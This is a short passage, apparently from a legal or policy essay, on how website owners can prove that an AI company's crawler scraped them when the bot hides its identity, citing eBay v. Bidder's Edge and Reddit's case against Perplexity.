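The second point is hardest to prove if the bot hides its identity. Even a log entry with the name "GPTBot" isn't enough unless the request came from one of OpenAI's published addresses. If the bot identifies itself as Chrome and uses home internet addresses, the log may not connect it to any company. The owner could ask a court to order a suspected operator or proxy company to hand over its records, but first needs some grounds for the suspicion.

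eBay faced this problem when Bidder's Edge began using proxies, but it had other evidence. Bidder's Edge showed eBay's auctions on its own website, had announced in a press release that it was listing them again, and admitted the crawling in court. Reddit could likewise point to its posts in Perplexity's answers. The owner has much less to go on if a company uses the articles only for training, because a model's output is poor evidence of where its training data came from.
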